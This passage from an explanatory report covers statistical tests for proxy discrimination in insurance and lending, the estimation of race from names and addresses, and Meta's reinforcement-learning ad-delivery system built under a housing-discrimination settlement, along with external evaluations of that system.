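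The results for later rounds also assume that someone whose score rises becomes more likely to repay. That is plausible if the loan paid for training that led to a better job. But a repaid loan can also raise the score without improving the borrower's finances. If the score rises by 75 points and the ability to repay stays the same, the next loan is no safer than the first, and the lender can no longer expect to gain from patience.

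A lender could test part of this with its own records by comparing applicants just above and just below its cut-off, who are nearly alike except that one group received loans. Credit bureaus also keep scores for refused applicants, so the effect of a loan on later scores is easier to observe than whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The comparison would cover only people near the present cut-off, so it would not show what happens to people with a repayment probability of 0.5, to whom a bank might lend under demographic parity.

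## Statistical tests for proxies and omitted variables

Outside auditors rarely have the records that a lender or insurer could use to check itself. A regulator or journalist may have only a list of prices or decisions, some of the factors behind them, and an estimate of each person's group. In most audits, the auditor fits regressions to this kind of data, and the findings depend heavily on which variables the auditor includes.

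### The coefficient-shift test

Let W be a suspected proxy, X the factors that the auditor accepts as legitimate, A the protected attribute and P the outcome. The auditor fits two linear regressions,

P = μ + φW + γX + error

P = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + error,

and compares φ with φ′. If part of W's coefficient came from the information W carries about A, the coefficient moves once A is in the regression. The earlier formula for omitted-variable bias gives the size of the move:

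φ − φ′ = κ × k,

where k is the average rise in A for each unit of W, holding X fixed.

Adding the group to a regression of losses on neighbourhood reduces North's coefficient from 60 to zero in both the first neighbourhood example and the night-driving example. A shift in the coefficient therefore does not show whether it results from group membership itself or from an unrecorded cause.

The choice of outcome is just as important. If an insurer ignores the group and the auditor regresses its prices on neighbourhood, the coefficient is again 60, but adding the group doesn't change it, because neighbourhood already determines the price exactly. The test therefore fails to detect the discrimination, which is entirely by proxy. The coefficient can shift only if the price depends on something the auditor's regression omits.

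The US Federal Trade Commission avoided this problem in 2007 by using claims costs as the outcome when it examined whether credit-based insurance scores were a proxy for race. The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* for life insurers would instead apply the test to approvals and premiums.

### Requiring evidence that the gap is small

Testing for conditional demographic parity takes only one regression, of the price on A and the legitimate factors X. The coefficient on A estimates the average gap between groups among people with the same X. An ordinary significance test assumes no gap and flags the system only if the estimated gap would be unlikely under that assumption. A small audit can therefore miss a large gap, and a very large audit will flag a gap of a few cents.

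Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance set by the auditor. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker borrow the method from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two drugs act alike. A system passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance, and it fails if the interval lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the auditor has insufficient information to decide. The table shows three invented audits with a tolerance of $18.50 in either direction.

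| Estimated gap | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$15 to $25 | No gap found | Insufficient information |
| $12 | $9 to $15 | Gap found | Pass |
| $40 | $30 to $50 | Gap found | Fail |

This puts the burden of proof on the firm, and an insurer close to the limit needs a lot of data to meet it. Suppose a pilot sample of 100 quotes estimates the gap with a standard error of $6, and the auditor wants an insurer within the tolerance to pass 80% of the time. If the true gap is $2, the audit needs about

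100 × 6² × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (18.5 − 2)² = 82 quotes.

If the true gap is $12, it needs about 526.

Colorado's draft combines the two approaches. As Huang and Hooker describe it, an insurer fails if a race coefficient is statistically significant and the gap exceeds 5% of the average premium, or 5 percentage points for approval rates. The second condition keeps large insurers from failing over a trivial gap. But a small insurer with a large gap can still pass because it has too little data for the coefficient to be statistically significant.

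### Prices without random error

Ordinary standard errors assume that each outcome contains random noise of about the same size. A pricing algorithm usually adds no random noise, since it always returns the same quote for the same profile. The regression residuals are instead the part of the pricing formula that the auditor's simpler model misses, such as a surcharge in certain districts. These residuals can be larger where minority residents live.

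Huang and Hooker therefore use what statisticians call a sandwich estimator for the variance of the coefficients:

(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ) (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

Here xᵢ lists the auditor's variables for quote i, including the protected attribute, and rᵢ is the residual. The middle term pairs each squared residual with its own profile, whereas the ordinary formula averages them over all profiles. The estimator measures the uncertainty that comes from which profiles the auditor happened to sample.

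The coefficient-shift test needs a further correction. Its two regressions use the same prices, so φ and φ′ rise and fall together from sample to sample, and

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′).

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice leaves out the covariance between the two estimates when computing the standard error of a coefficient's shift from one regression to another. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.018 and their correlation is 0.993, the standard error of the shift is 0.025 without the covariance and 0.002 with it. The covariance also matters when outcomes are noisy, because estimates from two regressions on the same data are correlated whether or not an algorithm produced the data.

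### Thirty-four car insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied both tests to 31,382 car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica collected for a 2017 investigation. The quotes came from 34 insurers in 923 zip codes, all for the same invented customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average premium was $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half of residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. Premiums were 35.5% higher in those 104 zip codes, but insurers' losses there were only 11.6% higher, according to the state's figures.

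The regressions controlled for these losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. Every insurer still charged 9% to 43% more in minority zip codes. At the average premium of $370, this is $34 to $158 a year. The table shows five of the insurers. The shift is the percentage change in the coefficient on state losses when the minority indicator is added to the regression, and a z-value above 1.645 counts as significant.

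| Insurer | Gap per year | Shift | z, standard formula | z, corrected | Flagged as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 7.4% | 0.82 | 9.91 | No |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | 0.37 | 4.53 | Yes |
| Garrison | $34 | 7.8% | 0.32 | 4.00 | No |

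No insurer had a significant shift under the standard formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flag an insurer only if its shift is significant and exceeds 10%, a threshold they chose themselves, and 16 insurers met both conditions. The paper twice reports 17 newly detected insurers, but its full results table shows 34 significant shifts and 16 flags.

The two tests are not independent. By the formula for the shift, each insurer's absolute shift equals its minority gap, measured in logarithms, times k. Since k depends only on the zip codes, which are the same for every insurer, it is about 0.09 for all of them. The coefficient-shift test therefore repeats the finding of a gap.

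Dividing the shift by the risk coefficient also has an odd effect. The test flags USAA Casualty, which has one of the smallest gaps, because its prices respond weakly to state losses, but it does not flag State Farm, whose gap is more than twice as large.

The printed formula for the corrected standard error also has a problem, because it uses the logarithm of the premium where the sandwich estimator uses the residual. Quoting premiums in cents instead of dollars would therefore change the standard error but not the shift, so the exact z-values are doubtful. The shifts probably still differ from zero, because for a fixed set of zip codes the shift is as significant as the gap, and every gap is more than seven times its standard error.

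All 34 insurers failed the equivalence test for conditional demographic parity, but this result depends on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required the gap to be within 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and also within a band based on the four-fifths rule, which allows prices up to 25% higher. Using only the four-fifths band, the published intervals imply that 17 insurers would pass, nine would fail and eight would have too little information for a verdict.

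The insurance industry objected that ProPublica's original analysis used average losses across all insurers, which are an imperfect measure of the risk each insurer faces. The objection is fair when judging a single company, because its own customers in a zip code may cost more than the average. It explains less well why all 34 gaps are in the same direction, although several of the insurers are sister companies with nearly identical prices. A shared omitted cause could still account for part of the pattern. For example, the loss figures date from 2012 to 2014, and the regressions explain on average only 44% of the variation in premiums.

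The data also contain no individual customers, so they show what one kind of driver would pay in different places, not what minority drivers actually paid. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not as proof against any insurer.

### Applying the tests to a trained policy

Neither the correction nor the Illinois study involves reinforcement learning, so extending them to a trained policy is an inference. Once training has stopped, a policy gives the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same state. An auditor can feed it a sample of states, regress the probability of approval on group and legitimate factors, and apply the sandwich estimator and an equivalence test, as with prices.

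If the policy has a memory, the auditor also has to supply its contents, because the same application may get a different decision after a different history. The auditor should also cluster standard errors by borrower, because one borrower's records over 12 months are not 12 independent observations.

The coefficient-shift test is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. A policy that observes only x, like the insurer that ignores the group, can rely heavily on proxies without producing a shift. An auditor would learn more by regressing the recorded return from an action on the state variables and then adding the group. A large shift in the coefficients would mean that the agent can predict its reward better by inferring group membership, or that reward and group membership both depend on an omitted cause.

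Sequential decisions also make it harder to choose control variables. If a lender's past refusals lowered one group's credit scores, comparing people with equal scores hides the effect of those refusals.

### Too few controls and too many

Controlling for such a score is an example of included-variable bias, in which a control absorbs the discrimination the auditor is looking for. The earlier example of an employer who demands needless schooling resembles the 1971 US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which a company's diploma requirement for promotion excluded many Black workers. But with too few controls, a real difference in qualifications can look like discrimination.

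Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose risk-adjusted regression to deal with both problems. The auditor first predicts the outcome that justifies the decision, such as repayment, from all the available information, including the protected attribute. The auditor then uses a regression to compare decisions between groups, controlling only for this predicted risk. A diploma affects the comparison only as far as it predicts repayment. Finally, the auditor calculates how much an unrecorded variable could change the result.

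Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a high income and a diploma. Applicants with a high income repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.6, whether or not they have a diploma. Applicants come from two equally large groups, a and b. In group a, 80% have a high income and 80% have a diploma. In group b, 50% have a high income and 40% have a diploma. Income and diplomas are independent within each group, so the bank approves 64% of group a and 20% of group b.

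| Auditor controls for | Average gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 points |
| Income and diploma | 0 points |
| Predicted risk | 26 points |

The last figure comes from high-income applicants, who make up 65% of the total. The bank approves 80% of them in group a and 40% in group b, a gap of 40 points, and 0.65 × 40 = 26. The raw gap of 44 points also includes the effect of the difference in income between the groups, which the bank can justify.

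Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they stop if they believe the person has a weapon, and the records show whether they found one. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of Black people and 58% of Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Controlling for every recorded variable lowered this ratio to about 1.2, while controlling only for the predicted risk of a weapon raised it to about 2.

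The risk-adjusted figure exceeds the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people). The full regression gave a low figure because it controlled for reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but hardly predict weapons. Differences in policing between areas did not explain the result either. When precinct and location type were added as controls, the ratio stayed at 2.0 for Black people and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people.

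The risk model learns only from people whom officers frisked, much as a lending model learns only from people who received loans. Suppose that people who give suspicious answers, which the records omit, have three times the odds of being frisked and three times the odds of having a weapon. If half of the people with a certain record give such answers, and officers frisk 40% of those who don't, they frisk 67% of those who do. If 2% of the frisked people with this record have weapons, the true rate among those not frisked is about 1.5%, but the model estimates 2%. If suspicious answers are more common in one group, this error distorts the comparison between groups.

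Jung and colleagues' sensitivity analysis repeats such calculations for hidden factors that can up to triple either odds and can have any prevalence in each group. To find a plausible limit, they used synthetic data in which they knew the true disparity and deleted 20 variables describing the reasons for a stop. A limit of three gave a range that included the true disparity. In the real data, Black and Hispanic people still had higher odds of being frisked across the whole range.

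Risk adjustment requires knowing what the decision is for. The purpose of a weapon search is fairly clear, but a hospital that used medical costs as the outcome would again find its score fair. Averaging over risk levels can also hide a reversal. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk and less often at high risk, so which group fared worse depends on how the auditor weights the risk levels.

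### Estimating race from names and addresses

All of these tests need the protected attribute. US rules generally forbid lenders from recording race except for mortgages, so auditors often estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which federal regulators used in a 2013 case that ended with an order for Ally, a car lender, to pay $80 million. It combines the racial make-up of a surname with that of an area:

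P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. A neighbourhood contains 1 in 10,000 of the state's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that a resident with this surname is Black is

1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6) = 73%.

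A newer version also uses first names. If the person's first name is half as common among Black people as among white people, the second weight falls to 0.8 and the probability to 57%. Both versions assume that name and address are independent within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, by Xin, Hooker and Huang, compares such estimates with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The version that uses first names was right for 81% of voters when it assigned each person to the most probable group. Of the voters it labelled Black, 73.9% reported being Black. The paper gives this figure as the accuracy for Black voters, but the method correctly identified only 65% of all Black voters and labelled 32% of them white.

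An average for a mislabelled group mixes several groups' prices. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 more than everyone else. In the North Carolina figures, 73.9% of people labelled Black are Black, as are 10.7% of those labelled white, so the measured gap is

$100 × (0.739 − 0.107) = $63.

An auditor could therefore clear an insurer whose real gap exceeds the limit.

Errors in estimated race can also inflate a gap, because they are not random. The method tends to assign people the most common race in their area, and address also affects car insurance prices. Xin and colleagues matched voters with average monthly premiums for their zip code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters' by reported race, but $3.42 higher by estimated race. If the errors had only mixed the groups at random, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71. With controls for age, sex and local economic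 conditions, the gap was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. These premiums varied only with zip code, age and sex, so the inflation may be larger here than for prices that also depend on individual driving records.

The coefficient-shift test is especially vulnerable when the suspected proxy is based on location. The race estimate also uses the address, which can strengthen its correlation with the proxy and so change k as well as κ. Xin and colleagues recommend treating results based on estimated race as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination. Other researchers calculate the range of gaps compatible with the uncertain labels, which fits well with a verdict of insufficient information.

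### Searching for unfair episodes

A regression estimates an average gap, which can be small even if a system occasionally treats someone very badly. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such cases in teams of agents that learn together. For an episode in which N agents receive total rewards x₁ to x_N, they use Jain's fairness index,

(Σ xᵢ)² / (N × Σ xᵢ²).

The index is 1 when all the rewards are equal and 1/N when one agent gets everything. Rewards of 10, 10 and 1 give 0.73. An episode counts as a fairness failure if its index is at or below a chosen threshold.

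The evolutionary search starts with random runs of the trained policy, then combines and changes promising episodes. It prioritizes episodes that a separate model predicts will be unfair and those where the policy's choice between actions was close, since a small change there can alter who benefits. With a limit of 18,000 episodes in each of three simulated environments, FairTest found on average 221% more failures than the strongest of four other methods. The improvement ranged from 43% to 412% across environments and learning algorithms.

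The number of failures does not measure how often the policy is unfair in normal use, because the search targets bad cases. The index also changes when the same constant is added to every reward. In one of the simulations, three predators chase a prey and lose reward according to their distance from it. Rewards of −1, −1 and −10 give an index of 0.47, but adding 20 to each raises it to 0.93, even though the chase is the same. Wang and Xie's method measures fairness among the agents, not between groups of people. A lender could adapt the search by replacing the index with a gap in approvals between applicants with the same legitimate factors.

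### What Colorado and New York require of insurers

Colorado's law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), forbids insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other attributes, including through algorithms or outside data such as credit scores and purchasing habits. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out how life, car and health insurers that use such data must control the risk of unfair discrimination, but only by race. Their boards must oversee these controls, and staff must keep an inventory of data sources and models and monitor the models' performance over time. Insurers remain responsible for models they buy from other companies.

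The regulation also requires insurers to describe their quantitative tests for unfair discrimination, which must follow standards that the division has not yet adopted. The division released a draft for life insurers in September 2023, and according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025), the industry presented its own version in June 2024. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the division excused life insurers from describing tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected descriptions in later ones. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that a version reissued on 10 June 2026 instead keeps the waiver in force until the division formally adopts testing rules, and extends it to car and health insurers.

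New York addresses the same problem in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7. As Huang and Hooker describe it, the version proposed in January 2024 would require insurers to show that the characteristics they use do not act as proxies that lead to unlawful discrimination, and to identify the variables that cause differences in outcomes between protected groups and others. The letter lists several possible measures, including ratios of approval rates and standardised differences in averages, but does not specify whether an insurer should control for legitimate risk factors first. Doing so would change the average gap in the Illinois data considerably, because part of the raw 35.5% difference reflects differences in losses.

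In late 2026, Connecticut proposed rules that would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

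## Meta's ad-delivery controller as a deployed case

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far only in simulators or on stored records. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deployed one in January 2023. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) influences who in the United States sees housing advertisements. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's state, actions and reward.

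### How a lawsuit led to the system

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Meta in 2018, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists three allegations: that Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics, that it offered a tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's customers, and that its own algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who in the chosen audience would see an ad.

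VRS addresses the delivery of ads. An advertiser can choose a neutral audience and still reach mostly one group. Facebook, for example, showed a STEM careers ad to more men than women. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes an effort to remove protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads, but it acknowledges that people's interests and activity can still skew delivery. If women click less on ads for physics jobs because they have had fewer role models in physics, a system that predicts clicks will show them fewer such ads.

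The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) therefore regulates the outcome. It required Meta to build a system that makes the audience that sees a housing ad more similar, in sex and estimated race, to the audience eligible to see it. Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The agreement would have lapsed within months if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets. They did so in January 2023, and a joint letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set the agreement to end on 27 June 2026.

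### The variance measure

Meta calls the gap between the two audiences "variance", although it is not the statistical quantity of that name. It counts impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. For each ad,

variance = ½ × Σ |delivered share of group g − eligible share of group g|,

with the sum taken over groups. If the eligible audience is split 50/50 between men and women and the impressions are split 40/60, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To close the gap, the system would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men.

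The eligible share weights each eligible person by the number of ads of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. If an ad's audience contains 100 men who saw 40 ads each and 100 women who saw 60 each, the eligible split is 40% men and 60% women, and an ad with that split of impressions has no variance. Because of this weighting, the system doesn't have to try to reach people who seldom open the app, but any group that Meta already shows fewer ads gets a lower target.

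The measure can also miss the exclusion of a small group. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and see none of the impressions, the variance is exactly 10% as long as no other group loses share. The settlement's main limit is 10%, so this ad would pass.

### State, action and reward

When a space for an ad opens up on someone's screen, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Each ad's total bid is

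advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score,

and the highest total wins. VRS sets the multiplier for housing ads, and a multiplier of 1 leaves the bid unchanged.

The state has two parts. One is a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a person's behaviour. Meta takes it from a model that predicts ad clicks, after excluding inputs that contain or derive from protected attributes. The other is the sign of each group's current gap, which shows, for example, whether the ad has reached too few or too many women. The sign doesn't show the size of the gap, so the controller reacts the same way to a shortfall of 1% and one of 20%.

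The action is to raise the bid or leave it alone. To set the multiplier for a raise, Meta calculated from past auctions how large a multiplier each housing ad would have needed to win. If the ad's bid was 4, its quality score 1 and the highest rival total 7, the required multiplier is (7 − 1)/4 = 1.5. The system uses one fixed multiplier, large enough for the ad to win about 40% of the time. In a second version, the controller lowers the bid whenever it would otherwise have left it alone, using a multiplier that puts the ad last about 85% of the time.

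The reward arrives after each batch of k impressions:

reward = −Σ sign(v_g) × (new impressions for group g),

where v_g is the group's delivered share minus its eligible share at the start of the batch. If women are under-served and 60 of 100 new impressions go to women, the reward is 60 − 40 = 20. For race, the system uses four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other), and all under-served groups count alike. If Black users are eight percentage points short and Hispanic users one point short, an impression for either earns 1, so the reward gives the controller no reason to help the group that is further behind.

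Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes and adds random noise to each batch's counts so that a total does not reveal any one person's group. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and each batch has 100 impressions, a group's count is uncertain by about 5% of the impressions after one batch. After 100 batches, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 50, or 0.5% of the 10,000 impressions. The measurements are therefore least reliable for small campaigns and at the start of large ones.

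### Why the problem is nearly a one-step problem

Timmaraju and colleagues observe that the controller's actions do not affect the next state within a batch, because the gaps stay fixed until the batch ends and the researchers treat a person's embedding as independent of bid decisions. The best policy is therefore to choose the action with the higher immediate reward, as in a contextual bandit, where each decision affects only its own reward. Q-learning and similar methods would be needlessly complicated.

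The independence is only approximate. Meta trains the embedding model on clicks and updates the embeddings daily, so an ad that VRS shows someone can influence that person's later embedding. This effect is probably small, because housing ads are only some of the ads a person sees. But unlike lending models that track a borrower's credit score, the design does not model whether seeing more housing ads changes where people apply or live.

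The controller receives only the total reward for a batch, not how much each impression contributed. Meta solves this problem with a neural network f that assigns a value to each impression. Training adjusts f until its values for a batch add up to the batch's reward.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose users have one of two embeddings, X and Y. Women are under-served, and they make up 70% of X users and 30% of Y users. A batch with 60 impressions for X users and 40 for Y users has an average reward of 8. A batch with 30 and 70 has an average reward of −16. The two equations

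60 f(X) + 40 f(Y) = 8

30 f(X) + 70 f(Y) = −16

give f(X) = 0.4 and f(Y) = −0.4. The controller then raises bids for X users only, although nobody has told it the gender of any individual.

Meta trains the network on data from a simulator in which a random policy chooses the actions. It keeps only the cases where a raised bid led to an impression. It also adds a mirrored copy of each batch with the signs of the gaps reversed, so that each group is under-served as often as over-served in the training data.

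### A proxy in the service of fairness

In the example, the value of an impression when women are under-served is

f(x) = P(woman | x) − P(man | x) = 2 P(woman | x) − 1.

This is a guess about gender, based on the same probability P(d | x) that makes an insurer's unaware price discriminatory. If the embedding carried no information about gender, f would be the same for everyone, and the controller would raise every bid or none, without favouring women over men. Timmaraju and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas. They claim only that the embeddings do not *directly* contain protected attributes.

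VRS needs the proxy that the actuarial correction removes, because it infers a person's group to counteract a skew already in the delivery system. A court might treat this inference as a use of the protected attribute, since the controller changes a person's chance of seeing an ad based on a guess about their gender or race.

Wrong guesses disadvantage people who are atypical of their group. If there are equal numbers of X and Y users, 30% of women are Y users. When women are under-served, the version that can lower bids makes these women less likely to see the ad.

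Small groups are harder to help. Suppose Black users make up 10% of the audience and are the only under-served group. An impression earns 1 if the user is Black and −1 otherwise, so the controller raises a bid only if the embedding implies a more than 50% chance that the user is Black. If the embedding is a weak proxy for race, very few users may meet that threshold.

VRS uses separate controllers for gender and race, each with one vote, and a tie counts as a vote against raising the bid. If women and Black users are both under-served, the race controller will typically vote to raise the bid for a Black man and the gender controller will vote against it, so his bid stays the same. In the version that also lowers bids, the tie apparently reduces his chance of seeing the ad, even though Black users are already under-served.

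### Meta's test results

Meta tested both versions against its ordinary delivery system, first in a simulator and then for two weeks in live auctions. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Test | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, raising bids only | 84% | 51% |
| Simulator, raising and lowering | 92% | 68% |
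| Live, raising bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Live, raising and lowering | 76% | 54% |

The live results were weaker than the simulated ones. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the infrastructure needed to serve ads in real time and to auction dynamics that the simulator does not reproduce. The system also worked less well for race than for gender. Four groups are harder to balance than two, and the difficulty of identifying members of small groups may have contributed.

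These reductions are relative, so a fall of 76% could mean that the share of ads above the limit dropped from 40% to 9.5%, or from 4% to about 1%. The results also omit how many people saw the ads and how much advertisers paid.

### The settlement's targets

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved it. The table shows the targets and the results from Guidehouse's first report and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

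| Attribute and limit | Target, April 2023 | Achieved | Target from December 2023 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the final targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions, which were 90.2% for gender and 80.1% for race at the 10% limit.

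Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. Both used totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Using invented data, Guidehouse also found that the privacy noise can make ads with few impressions look fairer than they are, because Meta does not let a noisy count fall below zero. Coverage also depended on the probability threshold for assigning someone to a racial group, and Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because it is standard practice. In Meta's real data, some samples of eligible users were too small and some impressions were missing, but Guidehouse calculated that these problems could not have changed the verdict.

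### The same ad with and without VRS

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently tested VRS in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran pairs of identical ads and declared one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with an audience of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and gender. Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers chose only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, then used each viewer's region to identify their race.

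Six ads, two attributes and three audiences gave 36 pairs. In all 18 race pairs, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. For gender, the variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was little to correct.

Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. This is somewhat circular, because it makes those ads look close to the target by construction. However, a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched more of the white voters than the Black voters to accounts, so the matched voters were 57% white and 43% Black, close to the estimated eligible shares of 58% and 42%.

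Ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. These are largely the same effect, since reaching that many fewer people on the same budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. For the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six pairs, which is levelling down. In a fifth pair, one group saw substantially less of it without a corresponding gain for the other.

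The rule for changing bids may partly explain the loss of reach. In the version that raises and lowers bids, a bid goes up only if both controllers signal an increase, and otherwise goes down. If the two signals were independent and each was equally likely to be up or down, bids would go up for a quarter of users and down for the rest. But the experiment measures the effect of the housing label, which may do more than switch on VRS. Meta's white paper describes removing protected characteristics from the models that deliver such ads, which could also change whom an ad reaches and at what cost. The paired ads also ran on different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so they may have faced different rival advertisers.

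Meta extended VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The settlement's targets do not apply to these ads, and Imana and colleagues found that VRS had a much weaker effect on them than on housing ads. Black users received 60% to 65% of the impressions of the hair product ad without VRS, 55% to 60% when the researchers declared it as an employment or credit ad, and 43% to 44% as a housing ad. The test used only one ad, and even the housing targets allow some ads to exceed the limit, but the result was similar for all three audiences.

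### What the settlement allows

Imana and colleagues also show that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without giving more people access to housing ads. Because the variance measure counts impressions, an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no gender variance if the eligible audience is half men and half women. They recommend counting each person reached only once instead.

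The terms also do not forbid levelling down, which a rule that total impressions must not fall would prevent.

Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. To see how much this matters, Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 US political ads with 1.3 billion impressions, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If these were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with 19% if Meta chose them at random. Meta could therefore apply VRS only to small advertisers and still comply. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole but don't claim that Meta has used it, and they recommend separate targets for large and small campaigns.

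Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that VRS covers only race and gender, not disability or national origin. Because it treats race and gender separately, an ad shown only to Black men and white women could have zero variance on both. Similarly, a firm can pass parity tests for sex and nationality while hiring no foreign women.

### Splitting the budget

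Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method to find out whether the extra cost is unavoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people from each group at a lower cost per person. This method is also easy for advertisers to understand, whereas VRS changes bids without telling them.

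Equal budgets can produce unequal audiences when one group costs more to reach. In the earlier advertising example, a click cost 15 cents from a woman and 10 cents from a man. Splitting $30 equally buys 100 clicks from women and 150 from men, which is far better than spending everything on men but still leaves women with only 40% of the clicks. A designer who wants equal numbers of clicks would have to spend more on women.

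Housing advertisers cannot split budgets this way themselves, because Meta does not let them target by gender and they seldom know their audience's race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do it for them, using the same race estimates as VRS. But VRS uses those estimates only in totals with added noise, while budget splitting would require Meta to assign each person to a campaign by race. This is more transparent than inferring race implicitly through an embedding, but closer to direct discrimination. Imana and colleagues offer the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished solution. Their paper does not include a response from Meta.

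### The settlement and the system in late 2026

The settlement is very probably no longer in force. Its term ended on 27 June 2026, and the court docket showed no request for an extension as of November 2025. The agreement called for a compliance report every four months, but the U.S. Department of Justice's web page about the case, last updated in January 2025, lists none after the fifth.

It is less clear whether VRS still runs. Ebadolahi described it as in use in June 2025. In July 2026, Austin's announcement carried no notice that VRS had been withdrawn, but this is weak evidence because Meta had not updated the page since December 2023. Without an extension, the settlement no longer requires Meta to operate VRS, meet the coverage targets or pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's housing ads, and the government's promise not to sue over these practices lasted only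 as long as the agreement.
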